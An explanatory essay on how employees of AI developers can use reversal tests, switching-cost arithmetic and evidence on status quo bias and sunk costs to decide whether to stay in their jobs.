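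The two versions can give different answers. In the version Quillette describes, an employee imagines working elsewhere, such as at a public institute that tests AI models, and asks whether they would leave for their real job. The trouble of moving then counts against the real job. An employee who would stay in both places might have status quo bias, or might sensibly dislike moving. The shorter version is easier to interpret because it is more like choosing a job while between jobs.

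A full swap better exposes the influence of money. Lifehacker supposes that many people would refuse to move to another city for an extra $13,000 in wages, and asks whether they would take a $13,000 pay cut to move back if they already lived there. A researcher who earns $600,000 at an AI developer and could earn $200,000 at the institute may feel that leaving would cost $400,000 a year. In the swapped case, the researcher already works at the institute, and the developer offers an extra $400,000 a year to do work the researcher considers dangerous. The sums are the same, but some people will find the offer much harder to accept than the salary they already earn.

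One applicant told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Anthropic's interview asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Applicants own no shares yet and want to make a good impression, so "I wouldn't mind" is easy for them to say. Employees could privately answer the same question again today, and if their answer has changed, their shares may be affecting their judgment about safety.

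### What a successor would do

Andy Grove's question at Intel resembles the entry question but applies to someone who is staying at the company. *The education of Andy Grove* (Tedlow, 2005) describes how Japanese competitors were driving Intel out of memory chips, the product it had built its identity on. Profits fell from $198 million in 1984 to less than $2 million in 1985. Grove, then Intel's president, asked its chief executive, Gordon Moore, what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore answered at once that the newcomer would get Intel out of memory chips. Grove then asked why the two of them shouldn't "walk out the door, come back, and do it ourselves".

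They did not ask whether they would join Intel. They asked what somebody without their history would do from their position, and this person would still have to pay for the change. In 1986, Tedlow reports, Intel dismissed some 8,000 people and lost more than $180 million. Grove's question therefore removes the attachment to past decisions and keeps the switching costs. Galef recommends something very similar under the name of the outsider test. A wording for an employee might be:

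> Suppose someone with your values and skills woke up tomorrow in your job, with your savings and your other options. What would they do?

This question is useful alongside the entry question because it concerns the decision the employee faces. But Grove found his decision hard to carry out even after he had a clear answer. He wrote that he had trouble getting the words out, and he let a manager persuade him to continue research on a product that both knew Intel had no plans to sell.

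The story is well known partly because leaving memory chips turned out so well. Tedlow also says that Grove nearly made the opposite mistake in the early 1990s. Grove had come to love a more elegant chip design and nearly abandoned the one that earned Intel its money, but two colleagues talked him out of it. "We almost wrecked the company," Grove said later. An imaginary successor might also throw away something valuable, so the employee should ask what reasons the successor would have and check whether they are good.

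### After a layoff

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test uses an outside event to move people away from the status quo, and asks whether they would go back. For a job, the simplest such event is a layoff:

> Suppose the company laid you off a year ago, for reasons that had nothing to do with you. You took the best job you could realistically get and have settled into it. Your old role is now open again. Would you apply?

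This wording separates the question of where the employee would be better placed from the unpleasantness of deciding to leave. In the story, somebody else made the decision, the goodbyes are long over and the new job is familiar. An employee who would not apply to return seems to prefer the other job once they are in it. They may then be staying in their current job because of status quo bias or the burden of moving, and that burden may be a good reason to stay.

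A "yes" is stronger evidence than a "no". Applying would mean a second upheaval within two years, so someone willing to go through it to get the old job back values something about the job besides its familiarity. Someone who says no may only be tired of moving.

The details of the story can bias the answer. "The company laid you off last week" makes the question about shock and paying rent, and "the company fired you" adds a grudge. Including a dream job that nobody has offered settles the answer in advance. The story should also include what would really happen to the old team in the year after the employee left. If a safety project would have collapsed, it has collapsed in the story too, and the employee might apply in order to rebuild it.

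A layoff moves a person between two options, so this is a loose version of Bostrom and Ord's test. A strict version needs a quantity that can go up or down. Suppose an employee spends two days a week on capabilities work and three on safety, and thinks that a shift in either direction would do harm. The company orders everyone to spend one more day on capabilities. The employee gets permission to move one day back to safety, which keeps the split at two and three. Then the company drops the order but leaves the permission in place, so the employee now spends one day on capabilities and four on safety. Would they ask to go back to two days of capabilities work? If not, they have a strong reason to seek that permission now, even without the order.

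### If you had joined last month

The last wording is aimed at the sunk-cost effect and changes only the past:

> Suppose your future here were exactly the same, with the same role, skills, pay and colleagues, but you had joined last month. Would you stay?

The employee in this story still works at the company and would have to resign to leave, so if the answer changes from "stay" to "leave", the years already worked are the most likely reason. An engineer who has worked for six years on a training method he now thinks nobody should use could imagine that a colleague handed it to him, complete, a month ago. If he would then drop it, he is probably still working on it because of the six years.

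It helps to compare the answer with the answer to the entry question. Sunk costs probably don't explain why an employee would stay after a month but would not join from outside. Status quo bias and switching costs are more likely explanations.

"Would you stay if you had only just started?" is a bad short form of the test because real beginners have less skill, fewer friends and less say in what happens, all of which affects the future. An employee who says they would leave may just be turning down a worse job than the one they have. The test should also keep the employee's promises in place. If an employee has promised a colleague to finish checking a model, the promise still counts, although they made it in the past.

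People outside the companies can use the same idea. Someone who has studied for two years to get a job at an AI developer, and now has doubts, can ask whether they would take the job if the qualifications had taken no time or effort to get.

### What to hold fixed

The wordings differ in which facts the employee has to imagine are not true. The table compares the entry question, the layoff story and the last-month version. The successor question would have the same entries as the last-month version, provided the successor knows what the employee knows.

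| | Between jobs today | Laid off a year ago | Joined last month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | As now | As now | As now |
| Role and future pay at the company | As now | As now, if you return | As now |
| Alternatives | All the real ones | You already have the best of them | All the real ones |
| Years served | Removed | Still in your past | Removed |
| Need to resign | Removed | You would have to leave the new job | As now |

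In the layoff story, the employee has still spent years at the old company, so sunk costs can still bias them towards returning. This makes the story a poor choice for someone who mainly suspects that sunk costs are influencing their decision.

The test should describe the employee's current role by what they did last month, because people easily picture the job they applied for instead. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting that applicants for risk-reducing roles try out for other roles, and it urges employees to notice if their own role changes. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier*, a post by someone about to join such a team, warns that a company may move researchers to less useful projects and that they may find this hard to notice at the time.

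Pay means everything the company will pay from now on, including unvested shares. If those shares have risen in value since the company granted them, it might offer a real newcomer less, but the employee should use their own figure. Vested shares belong to the employee whether they stay or leave, so they should appear on both sides of the comparison.

The alternatives should be jobs that the employee could get, at the salaries those jobs pay. 80,000 Hours lists government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofit research groups such as METR, think tanks and universities. A person who has not looked at any of these for three years does not know their alternatives and may have to make enquiries before answering.

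Present knowledge is the condition that people most often get wrong. They ask, "Knowing what I knew then, would I join again?" The same person with the same information would presumably make the same choice, so the question is nearly useless for deciding whether to stay. A yes may show that they acted reasonably at the time, which matters if somebody is blaming them, but it doesn't show whether the job is right today.

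Someone who was right to join may now be wrong to stay. A researcher might have joined when they reasonably thought that dangerous AI was decades away and there was plenty of time to make it safe, and might since have changed their mind about both. The reverse also happens. A researcher who joined without much thought because the company was famous may be making an excellent decision by staying if they have since become one of the few people who can recognise a certain kind of fault.

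The employee should also keep what they have learned from inside, such as how unreleased models behave and who really makes the decisions. The aim is to judge the job well, and this knowledge is the best evidence, even though an actual applicant would not have it. A separate difficulty is that someone who has absorbed a company's way of thinking may be unable to judge it freshly.

### When to ask again

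80,000 Hours' overall advice on working at AI developers is "it's complicated". It thinks some safety roles may be among the most useful jobs anywhere, and that people should avoid most other roles unless they have great trust in the company's leadership. Its guide doesn't include an entry question or a reversal test, but much of the advice concerns people who have already joined. 80,000 Hours last revised the guide substantially in August 2024, so its descriptions of particular companies are old.

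The guide advises employees to be ready to quit. It suggests they keep asking whether they could move to a job more clearly focused on doing good, and whether their present choices are making that harder. It also advises them to keep savings, and friends whose incomes do not depend on the company's success. It reports that some people stay longer than they think they should, because the pay is high and often rewards them for staying. This advice is about whether an employee *could* leave, whereas the wordings above are about whether they should want to. Both questions are worth asking, since a person who could not easily leave may struggle to consider whether they should.

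A newer page, 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?*, tells employees of the leading companies that they have "rare expertise and influence that may disappear soon". Its examples include OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities and obtained commitments from it. It also names two people who left OpenAI, one of whom is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute. If their influence really is temporary, employees who put off deciding whether to stay will miss the chance to use it, whichever choice is right for them.

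Drucker thought companies should ask the entry question about every product and policy every three years, according to the American Management Association's *Peter Drucker to the Rescue*. That is too slow for an industry where a team can lose its purpose within months. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier* recommends asking often whether one's work is still good for the world, but notes that doing so constantly might be stressful. 80,000 Hours lists the same stress among the drawbacks of these jobs.

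Taking the test on two fixed dates a year would be a reasonable compromise, with an extra round whenever the employee's role changes or the company breaks a commitment that mattered to them when they joined. They should write down each answer and the reasons for it. After three rounds, they could see whether they had reached the same conclusion each time for an entirely different reason, which no single answer would show.

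## Why refusing to join today need not mean leaving

An employee who answers "no" to the entry question has learned something about the job, but that answer alone is not a reason to resign. Joining and leaving are both disruptive, so a job that is not worth joining can still be worth keeping. Similarly, many homeowners would not buy the same flat again, but selling it would mean paying an agent, a lawyer and a removal firm to end up somewhere only slightly better.

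To interpret a "no", the employee needs to know how much worse than the alternative a job must be before leaving it pays.

### When to join and when to leave

Let V be the future value of the job minus the future value of the best alternative. V is positive if the job is better, and nothing in the past affects it. Value can include anything the person cares about, such as pay and happiness, but for someone worried about AI it will mostly be the good or harm their work does.

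Let c_in be the cost of entering the job from outside, and c_out the cost of leaving it. Then:

- Someone outside should join if V is greater than c_in.
- Someone inside should leave if V is less than −c_out.

Between these two thresholds lies the range of inaction, where it is right neither to join from outside nor to leave from inside.

"I would not join" therefore shows only that V, the job's advantage over the alternative, is no greater than c_in, the trouble of getting in. The job may be far worse than the alternative, slightly worse, or better by too little to justify that trouble.

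The range of inaction exists even for people who ignore sunk costs completely, so an insider who stays in a job they would not join need not be giving weight to those costs. *Hysteresis losses in economics* (2015) describes firms that enter a new market and spend money on research, advertising and a distribution network, none of which they can recover if they leave. A firm already in the market has spent that money, while a firm still outside would have to spend it to enter, so the two can face the same market and rightly make opposite choices. Economists call this effect hysteresis.

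Suppose that V is 0.6 and c_in is 1. An outsider should decline the job, because the entry cost of 1 is greater than the 0.6 they would gain. An insider should keep it, because they get the 0.6 without incurring the entry cost again. The size of their original entry cost is irrelevant.

To learn more than the plain entry question can tell them, an employee can set the entry costs to zero and ask about the size of the difference:

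> Suppose you could start tomorrow in your present role, with the trust and knowledge you have now, or in your best alternative, and you would lose nothing by making either move. Which would you prefer, and by how much?

Imagining oneself between jobs comes close to this, but one fresh start can cost more than the other, for instance if it means moving to another country. If the employee would choose the alternative with both costs at zero, V is negative. The employee then has to compare the size of V with c_out.

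Nobody can measure such a shortfall exactly, but an employee can estimate it by asking how many months in the other job would be worth as much as a year in this one. An employee who answers "about seven" values the present job at roughly 0.6 of the alternative.

### A worked example

Suppose we measure value in years of the person's best outside work, and that c_in and c_out are both 1, so a move in either direction loses as much value as a year of that work provides. This is probably too high for most people, but it keeps the arithmetic simple. Suppose also that a year in the job is worth 0.6, which is 0.4 less than a year of the alternative.

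Over two years, V is −0.8. An insider who stays gets 1.2 units of value. One who leaves gets 2 units from the alternative but loses 1 in moving, for a net 1.0, slightly less than staying. An outsider who joins also loses 1 in moving and so gets only 0.2, compared with 2.0 for staying out. The insider should therefore stay and the outsider should firmly refuse, even though both judge the same job correctly.

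Over five years, V is −2. Staying is now worth 3.0 and leaving is worth 4.0, so the insider should go.

| Years ahead | V | Value of staying | Value of leaving | Better choice for an insider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | Stay |
| 2 | −0.8 | 1.2 | 1.0 | Stay |
| 2.5 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Equal |
| 5 | −2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | Leave |
| 10 | −4.0 | 6.0 | 9.0 | Leave |

The break-even point is c_out divided by the yearly shortfall, here 1 divided by 0.4, or two and a half years. It is proportional to c_out, so if moving meant losing only three months of outside work, leaving would break even after seven and a half months.

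### When little time is left

Some employees expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, within a few years. They may think only the work they do before then will matter. That would leave them little time to make up for what they lose by moving, so their current job would have to fall further short of the alternative each year to justify leaving.

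If switching in either direction loses 1 unit of value and ten years remain, the range of inaction runs from 0.1 a year worse than the alternative to 0.1 a year better. With two years left, it runs from 0.5 a year worse to 0.5 better. With one year left, an insider should leave only if the job is worse than the alternative by more than 1. A year of the best outside work is worth exactly 1, so the insider should leave only if the job does more harm than good.

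Oddly, this implies that if two colleagues agree their job is worse than the alternative by 0.4 a year, the one who thinks transformative AI is decades away should leave and the one who expects it in two years should stay. The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the shortfall is the same every year. An employee who fears a catastrophe may well think most of the harm will come near the end of that period.

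Suppose the company will begin using its models to automate AI research in the second of the two years, and the employee thinks their own work would then do real damage. The job is worse than the alternative by 0.4 in the first year and by 1.6 in the second, so V is −2, the same as for five ordinary years. Staying is worth 0.6 in the first year and −0.6 in the second, a total of zero. Leaving is worth 1, so the employee should leave even though only two years remain.

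The last years can also favour staying. A safety researcher's job might be worse than the alternative by 0.4 in the first year and better by 1.5 in the second, because the researcher would then be testing the models that matter most. V is then 1.1, which is enough to justify joining from outside as well as staying.

Timing also affects how much an employee loses by changing jobs. Someone who spends the decisive year looking for work and learning a new job loses more than someone who did so a year earlier. An employee who expects to leave before that year therefore has a reason not to delay.

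An employee who always thinks that two years remain will decide to stay each time they ask, and after five years they will have lost 2 units to avoid a one-time loss of 1. One remedy is to consider all the dates they find plausible, not just the most likely one. If it is equally likely that two years or ten years remain, V is the average of −0.8 and −4, which is −2.4, so leaving is better. Waiting two years to find out would lose 0.8 for certain and, half the time, another 1 from moving, for an average loss of 1.3, compared with 1 for leaving now.

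### The value of waiting

Uncertainty about how good a job will be pushes the two thresholds further apart. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, showed the same effect for a firm that must pay to start production and pay again to stop, when the price of its product rises and falls unpredictably, as a random walk.

Suppose a factory costs $10 million to open, $2 million to close and $4 million a year to run, and the interest rate is 5%. If prices never changed, the owner should open it if yearly revenue would be above $4.5 million, which covers the running costs and the interest on the opening cost. The owner should close it if revenue is below $3.9 million, because the yearly loss is then more than the interest on the closing cost. Dixit showed that when the price fluctuates, the owner should wait for revenue to rise further above $4.5 million before opening and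 fall further below $3.9 million before closing.

The thresholds for opening and closing a factory differ because acting uses up the option to wait. The owner of a closed factory can still open it later, after seeing where the price goes, and the owner of an open factory can still close it. Either option is worth keeping as long as the price might change direction. In Dixit's calculations, the gap between the thresholds was significant even when the sunk costs were small.

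Dixit (1992), in *Investment and Hysteresis*, uses this theory to explain why firms stay in business for long periods while losing money. Staying can look like status quo bias even when it is rational. But biased managers would also keep unprofitable businesses open, so the fact that firms stay open does not show how often they are right to do so.

The same reasoning can apply to an employee. Suppose that four years of useful work remain and that leaving would mean a loss of 1. This year the job will be worse than the alternative by 0.4. The company will decide by the end of the year whether to adopt a strict safety policy, and both outcomes are equally likely. For the remaining three years, the job will be better than the alternative by 0.4 a year if the company adopts the policy and worse by 1.2 a year if it does not. On average the job is worse by 0.4 in every year, so V is −1.6, and by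 the simple rule the employee should leave now and accept the loss of 1.

Waiting is better, with an average loss of only 0.3. The employee loses 0.4 in the first year. There is then an even chance that the policy is adopted and they gain 1.2 by staying, or that they leave and lose 1.

This advantage depends on learning something and acting on it. If the year brought no news, the employee would lose 0.4, still have reason to leave, and end up with a total loss of 1.4. An employee who waits but stays whatever the company decides loses 1.6 on average, the worst result. Anyone who stays to find out more should therefore write down what news would make them leave and when they expect it.

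Dixit's firm also risks only its own money while it waits, and it can wait as long as it likes. An employee who works on something dangerous may cause harm while waiting. In the example, waiting stops being worthwhile if the job is worse than the alternative by more than 1.1 in the first year. Waiting is also worth less when transformative AI is close, because less time remains to use what one learns. A firm that waits too long can close with a loss, but quitting can't undo a catastrophe that has already happened.

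Research may call for a quicker exit. *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (Weeds, 1999) models a firm deciding whether to start or abandon a research project with unpredictable results. As in Dixit's model, the firm should wait for better prospects before it starts. Once it has started, however, it may do best to abandon the project quickly as the prospects worsen, sometimes while it still expects a profit. Neither model is about employees, but together they show that uncertainty about the future is not a sufficient reason to stay.

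### Whether an employee could come back

Dixit's firm can always return to the market if it pays the entry cost again. An employee who leaves can probably return to the industry more easily than to the same position. Skilled researchers move between AI developers, and the companies compete hard for them. But the old role may have gone to someone else, the project may have ended, and a person who publicly criticised the company while leaving is presumably less likely to get an offer than one who left quietly.

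Access to information is particularly hard to regain. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, observes that for now AI developers alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Someone who leaves keeps what they know, subject to any duty of confidentiality, but stops learning about new incidents and models, so their knowledge may be out of date within months.

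Staying is not fully reversible either. An employee can leave later, but leaving doesn't undo the work they have already done. If an engineer makes a training method more efficient and then resigns, the company keeps the improvement.

Employees who stay also can't be sure of keeping their position, as the dismissals that Nolan wrote about show. Suppose that an employee's influence is worth 0.5 a year. Over five years, it would be worth 2.5 if it were certain to last. If there is a one-in-five chance each year of losing it through dismissal, a reorganisation or a new manager, its expected worth is only about 1.7.

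Some employees may be able to take unpaid leave or a temporary post at another organisation instead of resigning. They could then return, and a few months in the alternative job would teach them more about V than a thought experiment would. This does not help if the decisive work will happen while they are away, or if the company would refuse to allow it.

### Which costs count

The calculation goes wrong if an employee counts something that leaving would not change, or counts the same loss twice. The table shows where the main items belong.

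| Item | Where to count it |
|---|---|
| Years already served | Nowhere, because they are sunk |
| Vested shares that the employee keeps either way | Nowhere, because they are the same for both options |
| Unvested shares | In V, as future pay |
| Trust, seniority and inside knowledge | In V, as part of what the employee can achieve |
| Job search, time between jobs, a slow start elsewhere | In c_out |
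| Disruption to a project during the handover | In c_out |

Trust and seniority, like skills, took years to build but are still useful. When a senior researcher says a model is not ready for release, managers may delay the release, but they might ignore a newcomer who said the same thing.

A real entrant would lack these assets, which can change the answer. Suppose a newcomer would do 0.4 less good a year in the role than in the alternative, but an incumbent's standing adds 0.3 a year. The job is then worse for the incumbent by only 0.1 a year. Over five years, V is −2 for the newcomer and −0.5 for the incumbent, so with a leaving cost of 1, the incumbent should stay. An employee who imagined joining as a stranger would use −2 and wrongly conclude that they should leave.

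Employees can easily overvalue their influence, since most people would like to think they have some. To check, an employee can list the decisions from the past year that came out differently because of them and that a competent newcomer could not have changed. If the list is empty, they should value their influence at close to zero unless they can say why next year will be different. Inside knowledge needs a similar check, because knowing about a safety incident does good only if the employee can act on it, such as by persuading the company to fix the cause.

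Anthropic's employees also have some formal influence. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public, describes a special class of stock for employees other than the co-founders. This stock has no financial value but carries a vote on certain limited matters. The filing also describes the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that generally chooses a majority of the company's directors and whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

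If the founders need the employees' support to do this, a worried employee could use their vote to protect the trust, and would presumably lose that vote by leaving. But the staff is large and the question may never arise, so the vote probably adds very little to V compared with what the employee does in an ordinary working week.

### Shares and exit terms

Giving up shares is often the largest financial cost of leaving, and how much an employee loses depends on the vesting schedule. According to Walker (2025), in *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*, new employees at startups usually wait a year, known as a cliff, for the first 25% of their shares.

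Suppose an engineer receives shares worth $800,000 that vest over four years, with a one-year cliff and equal monthly portions after that. She gets nothing if she resigns after eleven months, but $200,000 if she stays one more month, and about $16,700 for each month after that. Waiting a few weeks for the cliff may be sensible if the work does little harm in the meantime. Waiting for the next monthly portion is just continuing to work for pay. Another portion is always a month away, so waiting for the next one can never be a reason to leave later instead of now.

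AI developers have been shortening or removing the cliff. OpenAI cut its waiting period from twelve months to six in April 2025 and told staff that December that it would end it altogether, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI made a similar change in the summer of 2025. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI wanted to let new employees take risks without fearing that they would lose their job before getting any shares. The change also means that a new employee who resigns over safety gives up less money. Without a cliff, the engineer in the example could leave after eleven months with about $183,000.

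Anthropic still had its six-month wait in September 2026, and the researcher Jacob Coxon left before it was over. According to Axios, he kept shares in OpenAI, a previous employer, so leaving a company does not always mean giving up shares that have already vested.

Vested shares are of limited use to someone who cannot sell them, but recent sales have been open to former employees. Gülen (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was offering to buy shares from current and former employees at a valuation of about $350 billion. OpenAI's sale of roughly $7 billion of shares, at a valuation of $852 billion, was also open to both groups, according to 李's *IPO前再套现*. Former employees cannot be sure of being included next time, so an employee of a private company may reasonably value their vested shares slightly less if they leave.

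This matters less at a company whose shares trade on a stock exchange. Anthropic (2026) priced the shares in its first public sale at $83 on 18 November. But insiders cannot sell all their shares at once. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) reported that they still held billions of shares under a lock-up, a temporary ban on selling. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) said the company's amended filing listed later dates when more shares might become eligible for resale. SpaceX, which owns xAI, has a staggered lock-up that runs until mid-2027, according to The Standard's *Anthropic plans to publicly unveil IPO prospectus after Labor Day*.

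Unless their agreement treats leavers differently, an employee who resigns during a lock-up can sell the shares they already own on the same date as if they had stayed. The lock-up therefore gives them no reason to stay, but they may decide to stay until they can sell because a lock-up is easy to mistake for vesting.

Exit agreements can add to the cost of leaving. Some companies ask leavers to promise not to criticise them. If signing earns only a few weeks' extra salary, a leaver can refuse at little cost. But if refusing would put vested shares at risk, those shares become a cost of leaving after all, or at least of leaving and speaking freely. OpenAI had such terms until a public outcry led it to drop them in 2024. The documents an employee has signed are a better basis for estimating c_out than colleagues' recollections, which may be out of date.

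This only ensures that an employee weighs the correct amount of money. It doesn't settle the moral question of how much weight they may give to their own money when their work puts other people at risk.

### How inflated costs bring the bias back

The range of inaction gives an employee a legitimate reason to stay in a job they would not join, but a biased employee can also use it as an excuse. Almost any "no" to the entry question is compatible with staying if the burden of leaving is great enough. The employee is the one who estimates that burden, and an employee who wants to stay can easily exaggerate it. Bostrom and Ord warn that transitional burdens are "easy to overstate".

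One common error is to count a loss twice. Suppose an employee judges that the job is worse than the alternative by 0.4 a year, even counting the influence it gives them. Over five years V is −2, and with a leaving cost c_out of 1 they should go. Then they remember that they would lose their influence, which they value at 0.3 a year, and add 1.5 to c_out. Staying now seems right because c_out is 2.5, but only because they have counted their influence in both V and c_out.

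Another error is to treat a temporary setback as permanent. An employee may assume they will always be as slow in a new job as in the first month. They can make better estimates by asking people who have already left how long it took to find work and become useful again. Those who are happy with their decision may be more eager to talk about it, so the employee should also try to find some who regret it.

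Share prices can also inflate the apparent cost of leaving. MarketWatch reported that Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading and closed at $88.30 on 20 November. For an employee with 10,000 unvested shares, that apparent cost fell by $232,000 within days, although the work had not changed. Someone who remembers the highest price will overestimate what they would give up.

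Employees can catch all these errors by working backwards. If V is −2, staying is right only if leaving would lose more than two years of the employee's best outside work. This is often hard to believe of someone who could start a new job within three months. Employees can also compare their estimate with what they tell people they are trying to recruit. Someone who assures a friend at another company that changing jobs is easy, but estimates that their own departure would lose two years' work, should explain the difference.

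An employee who is angry with the company may make the opposite mistake and set c_out, the cost of leaving, at zero, forgetting the colleague who would have to take over a half-finished safety test. The employee should estimate c_out before working out V, while they do not yet know which figure would give them the answer they want.

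## Experiments on status quo bias, sunk costs and ways to reduce them

Applying reversal tests to a job is worthwhile only if people favour what they already have and if imagining a different starting point weakens this preference. Experiments support the first claim fairly well. The evidence for the second comes mostly from comparing people who read different versions of a question, whereas a single employee has to consider all the versions and already knows which one is true.

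### Holding a job and being offered it

Samuelson and Zeckhauser gave a questionnaire to 486 students, mostly first-year MBA students, who answered it in class without pay. For each decision, some students read a neutral version in which every option was new, while others read a version in which one option was already in place. No student saw two versions of the same decision, so none could notice the difference and correct for it.

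One of the decisions was about jobs. In the neutral version, the student had just finished a graduate degree and had offers of teaching posts that differed in location, prestige, salary and the chance of a permanent position. In the other versions, the student already worked at one of the colleges. The table shows how many chose each post when only two were offered, with group sizes in brackets.

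| Post | Already held it | Neutral version | Held the other post |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Coast | 80% (20) | 74% (31) | 21% (38) |
| West Coast | 79% (38) | 26% (31) | 20% (20) |
| A second West Coast post | 80% (20) | 77% (22) | 68% (22) |
| Midwest | 32% (22) | 23% (22) | 20% (20) |

The neutral version resembles the entry question because it places the person between jobs. In the first pair, holding the West Coast post raised the share who chose it from 26% to 79%. If these students were typical, about two-thirds of those who kept the post would have turned it down as a new offer. But the groups were small, and in the second pair the post a student already held made little difference.

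Some of the effect in the first pair may also be sensible. Somebody who already works on the West Coast would have to move across the country to take the other post, and the question did not rule out the cost of moving. Samuelson and Zeckhauser reworded several of their other questions to play down the cost of switching, and the answers did not change significantly. They did not try this with the job question, where the cost of switching is most obvious.

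They summed up all the questions of this type in two equations. If a share *n* of people would choose an option in the neutral version, then:

- 0.17 + 0.83*n* choose it when it is the status quo.
- 0.83*n* choose it when something else is the status quo.

The difference is always 17 percentage points, so on average the status quo determined the choice of about one student in six. Being the status quo increases an option's share most when few people would choose it afresh. An option that 20% would choose afresh rises to 34%, while one that 90% would choose rises only to 92%.

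In *Revisiting the status quo bias*, Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021) repeated four of the questions with American adults recruited online, 311 in one round and 316 in another. They published their analysis plan in advance, which stops researchers from choosing the most favourable analysis afterwards. The repeat was worth doing because, by their estimate, the original study had on average only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported.

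Three of the four effects replicated, including the one for college jobs, which was larger than in the original. The effect for the colour of a new car mostly failed to appear. Xiao and colleagues point out that changing the colour would cost the buyer nothing, and that people usually know which colours they like. With a job, a person can easily imagine the burden of moving and the risk of disliking the new place. Xiao and colleagues could not test this explanation, but if it is right, part of what looks like status quo bias in the job question is a reasonable response to burdens and risks that the question left out.

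Two further questions from 1988 resemble the tests for a job more closely. In one, students imagined running a small consulting firm that could move between an old office and a newer, better-placed one, with the new landlord paying for the move. Students who started in the old office would pay extra rent to move, on average about 10% of the newer building's rent. Students who started in the newer building wanted a rent cut of about 22% to move to the old one. Without status quo bias, the two figures should have been nearly equal. This is the same method as swapping an employee's present job and the alternative, except that different people answered each version.

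The other question involved a quantity, as a strict reversal test does. Students had to divide a reservoir's water between a town and nearby farmers during a drought. The versions differed only in how much water the previous commissioner had given the town. As that amount rose from 100,000 to 300,000 acre-feet, the average amount the students gave the town rose from 153,000 to 200,000. Their average rose by about a quarter as much as the previous commissioner's allocation, though they knew nothing else about that commissioner. An employee who feels that two days a week of capabilities work is about right might feel the same about three if the company had started them on three.

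### Things people really had

The gift experiment that Bostrom and Ord discuss used real objects, unlike the experiments above, in which the students never held the posts or ran the firm. Students received either a decorated mug or a large Swiss chocolate bar for filling in a form, and could then swap by raising a card marked "Trade". Because the gifts were assigned by chance, about half the students should have received the one they liked less, yet roughly 90% kept what they had. The effort of swapping cannot explain this, but attachment to the gift might.

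A survey of electricity customers in California more closely resembles the decision to stay in a job, because the customers had lived with their status quo for some time. One group had much more reliable service than the other. Each customer chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In the high-reliability group, 60.2% preferred the service they already had, and only 5.7% preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. In the low-reliability group, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% preferred the other group's.

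These customers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, so the groups' needs may have differed. A household that often loses power may also have adapted, perhaps by buying a generator, and would then gain less from better service. Long-serving employees adapt to their jobs in a similar way.

Xiao and colleagues also cite a comparison of car insurance in two American states with different defaults. In Pennsylvania, 75% of drivers kept their full right to sue after an accident, though they could have given it up for a lower premium. In New Jersey, drivers had to pay more to get the full right, and only 20% did. The states differ in other ways, but probably not by enough to explain a gap of 55 percentage points.

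People do not seem to notice status quo bias in themselves. When Samuelson and Zeckhauser discussed the results with their students, most accepted that the group had shown the bias but doubted that they had shown it themselves. An employee's feeling that they would choose their job even if they didn't already have it is therefore weak evidence that they would. The researchers saw no obvious remedy beyond urging people to weigh all their options evenly.

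### Sunk costs in theatres and boardrooms

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, describe a field test at a university theatre. They sold season tickets to the first 60 people at the box office at a randomly assigned price of $15, $13 or $8. They excluded six people who had bought as couples and counted the tickets the other 54 used. In the first half of the season, people who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 and 3.29 for the two discounted groups. In the second half, the groups did not differ significantly.

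This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. The difference reached the usual threshold for significance only because Arkes and Blumer used a one-sided test, which covers only effects in the predicted direction and so requires a smaller difference than a two-sided test. It is also odd that a $7 discount reduced attendance no more than a $2 discount.

Later field tests have had mixed results. In *Tuition Fees and Sunk-cost Effects*, Ketel, Linde and colleagues gave random discounts to students who had signed up for extra tutorials. In the full sample, students who paid more did not attend more. An earlier version of the paper, *Tuition Fees as a Commitment Device*, reports a significant effect among the 45% of students classed as prone to sunk-cost thinking. Effects in subgroups are easier to find by chance, but some people may well be more susceptible than others.

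Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Ichiba and Stalinski, in *To the Depths of the Sunk Cost*, call the sunk cost effect "empirically elusive" and argue that discounts may be a poor way to look for it. In their model, people judge outcomes against a reference point. Someone who expected to pay $15 but paid $8 might feel that they had gained $7, rather than that they had less to lose by skipping a play.

The effect is much larger in imaginary cases. Arkes and Blumer asked students to imagine running an airline that had spent $10 million developing a plane invisible to radar. The project was 90% complete when a rival began selling a faster and cheaper plane of the same kind. Of 48 students, 41 said they would spend the rest of the budget on finishing the project. Another 60 students read that an employee had just proposed such a plane, which would cost $1 million and face the same superior rival. Only 10 said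 they would start the project.

The comparison takes almost the same form as the entry question. About 85% of one group would continue the project, while only 17% of the other would start it, although both groups faced the same further cost for an inferior plane.

Arkes and Blumer also asked other students how likely the plane was to succeed financially. Those whose company had already invested put the chance at 41% on average, and those starting fresh put it at 34%. Considering only a project's future may therefore not remove the influence of sunk costs, because past spending may already have made that future look better. An employee who has spent six years on a research method has reason to doubt both their forecast for it and their wish to continue.

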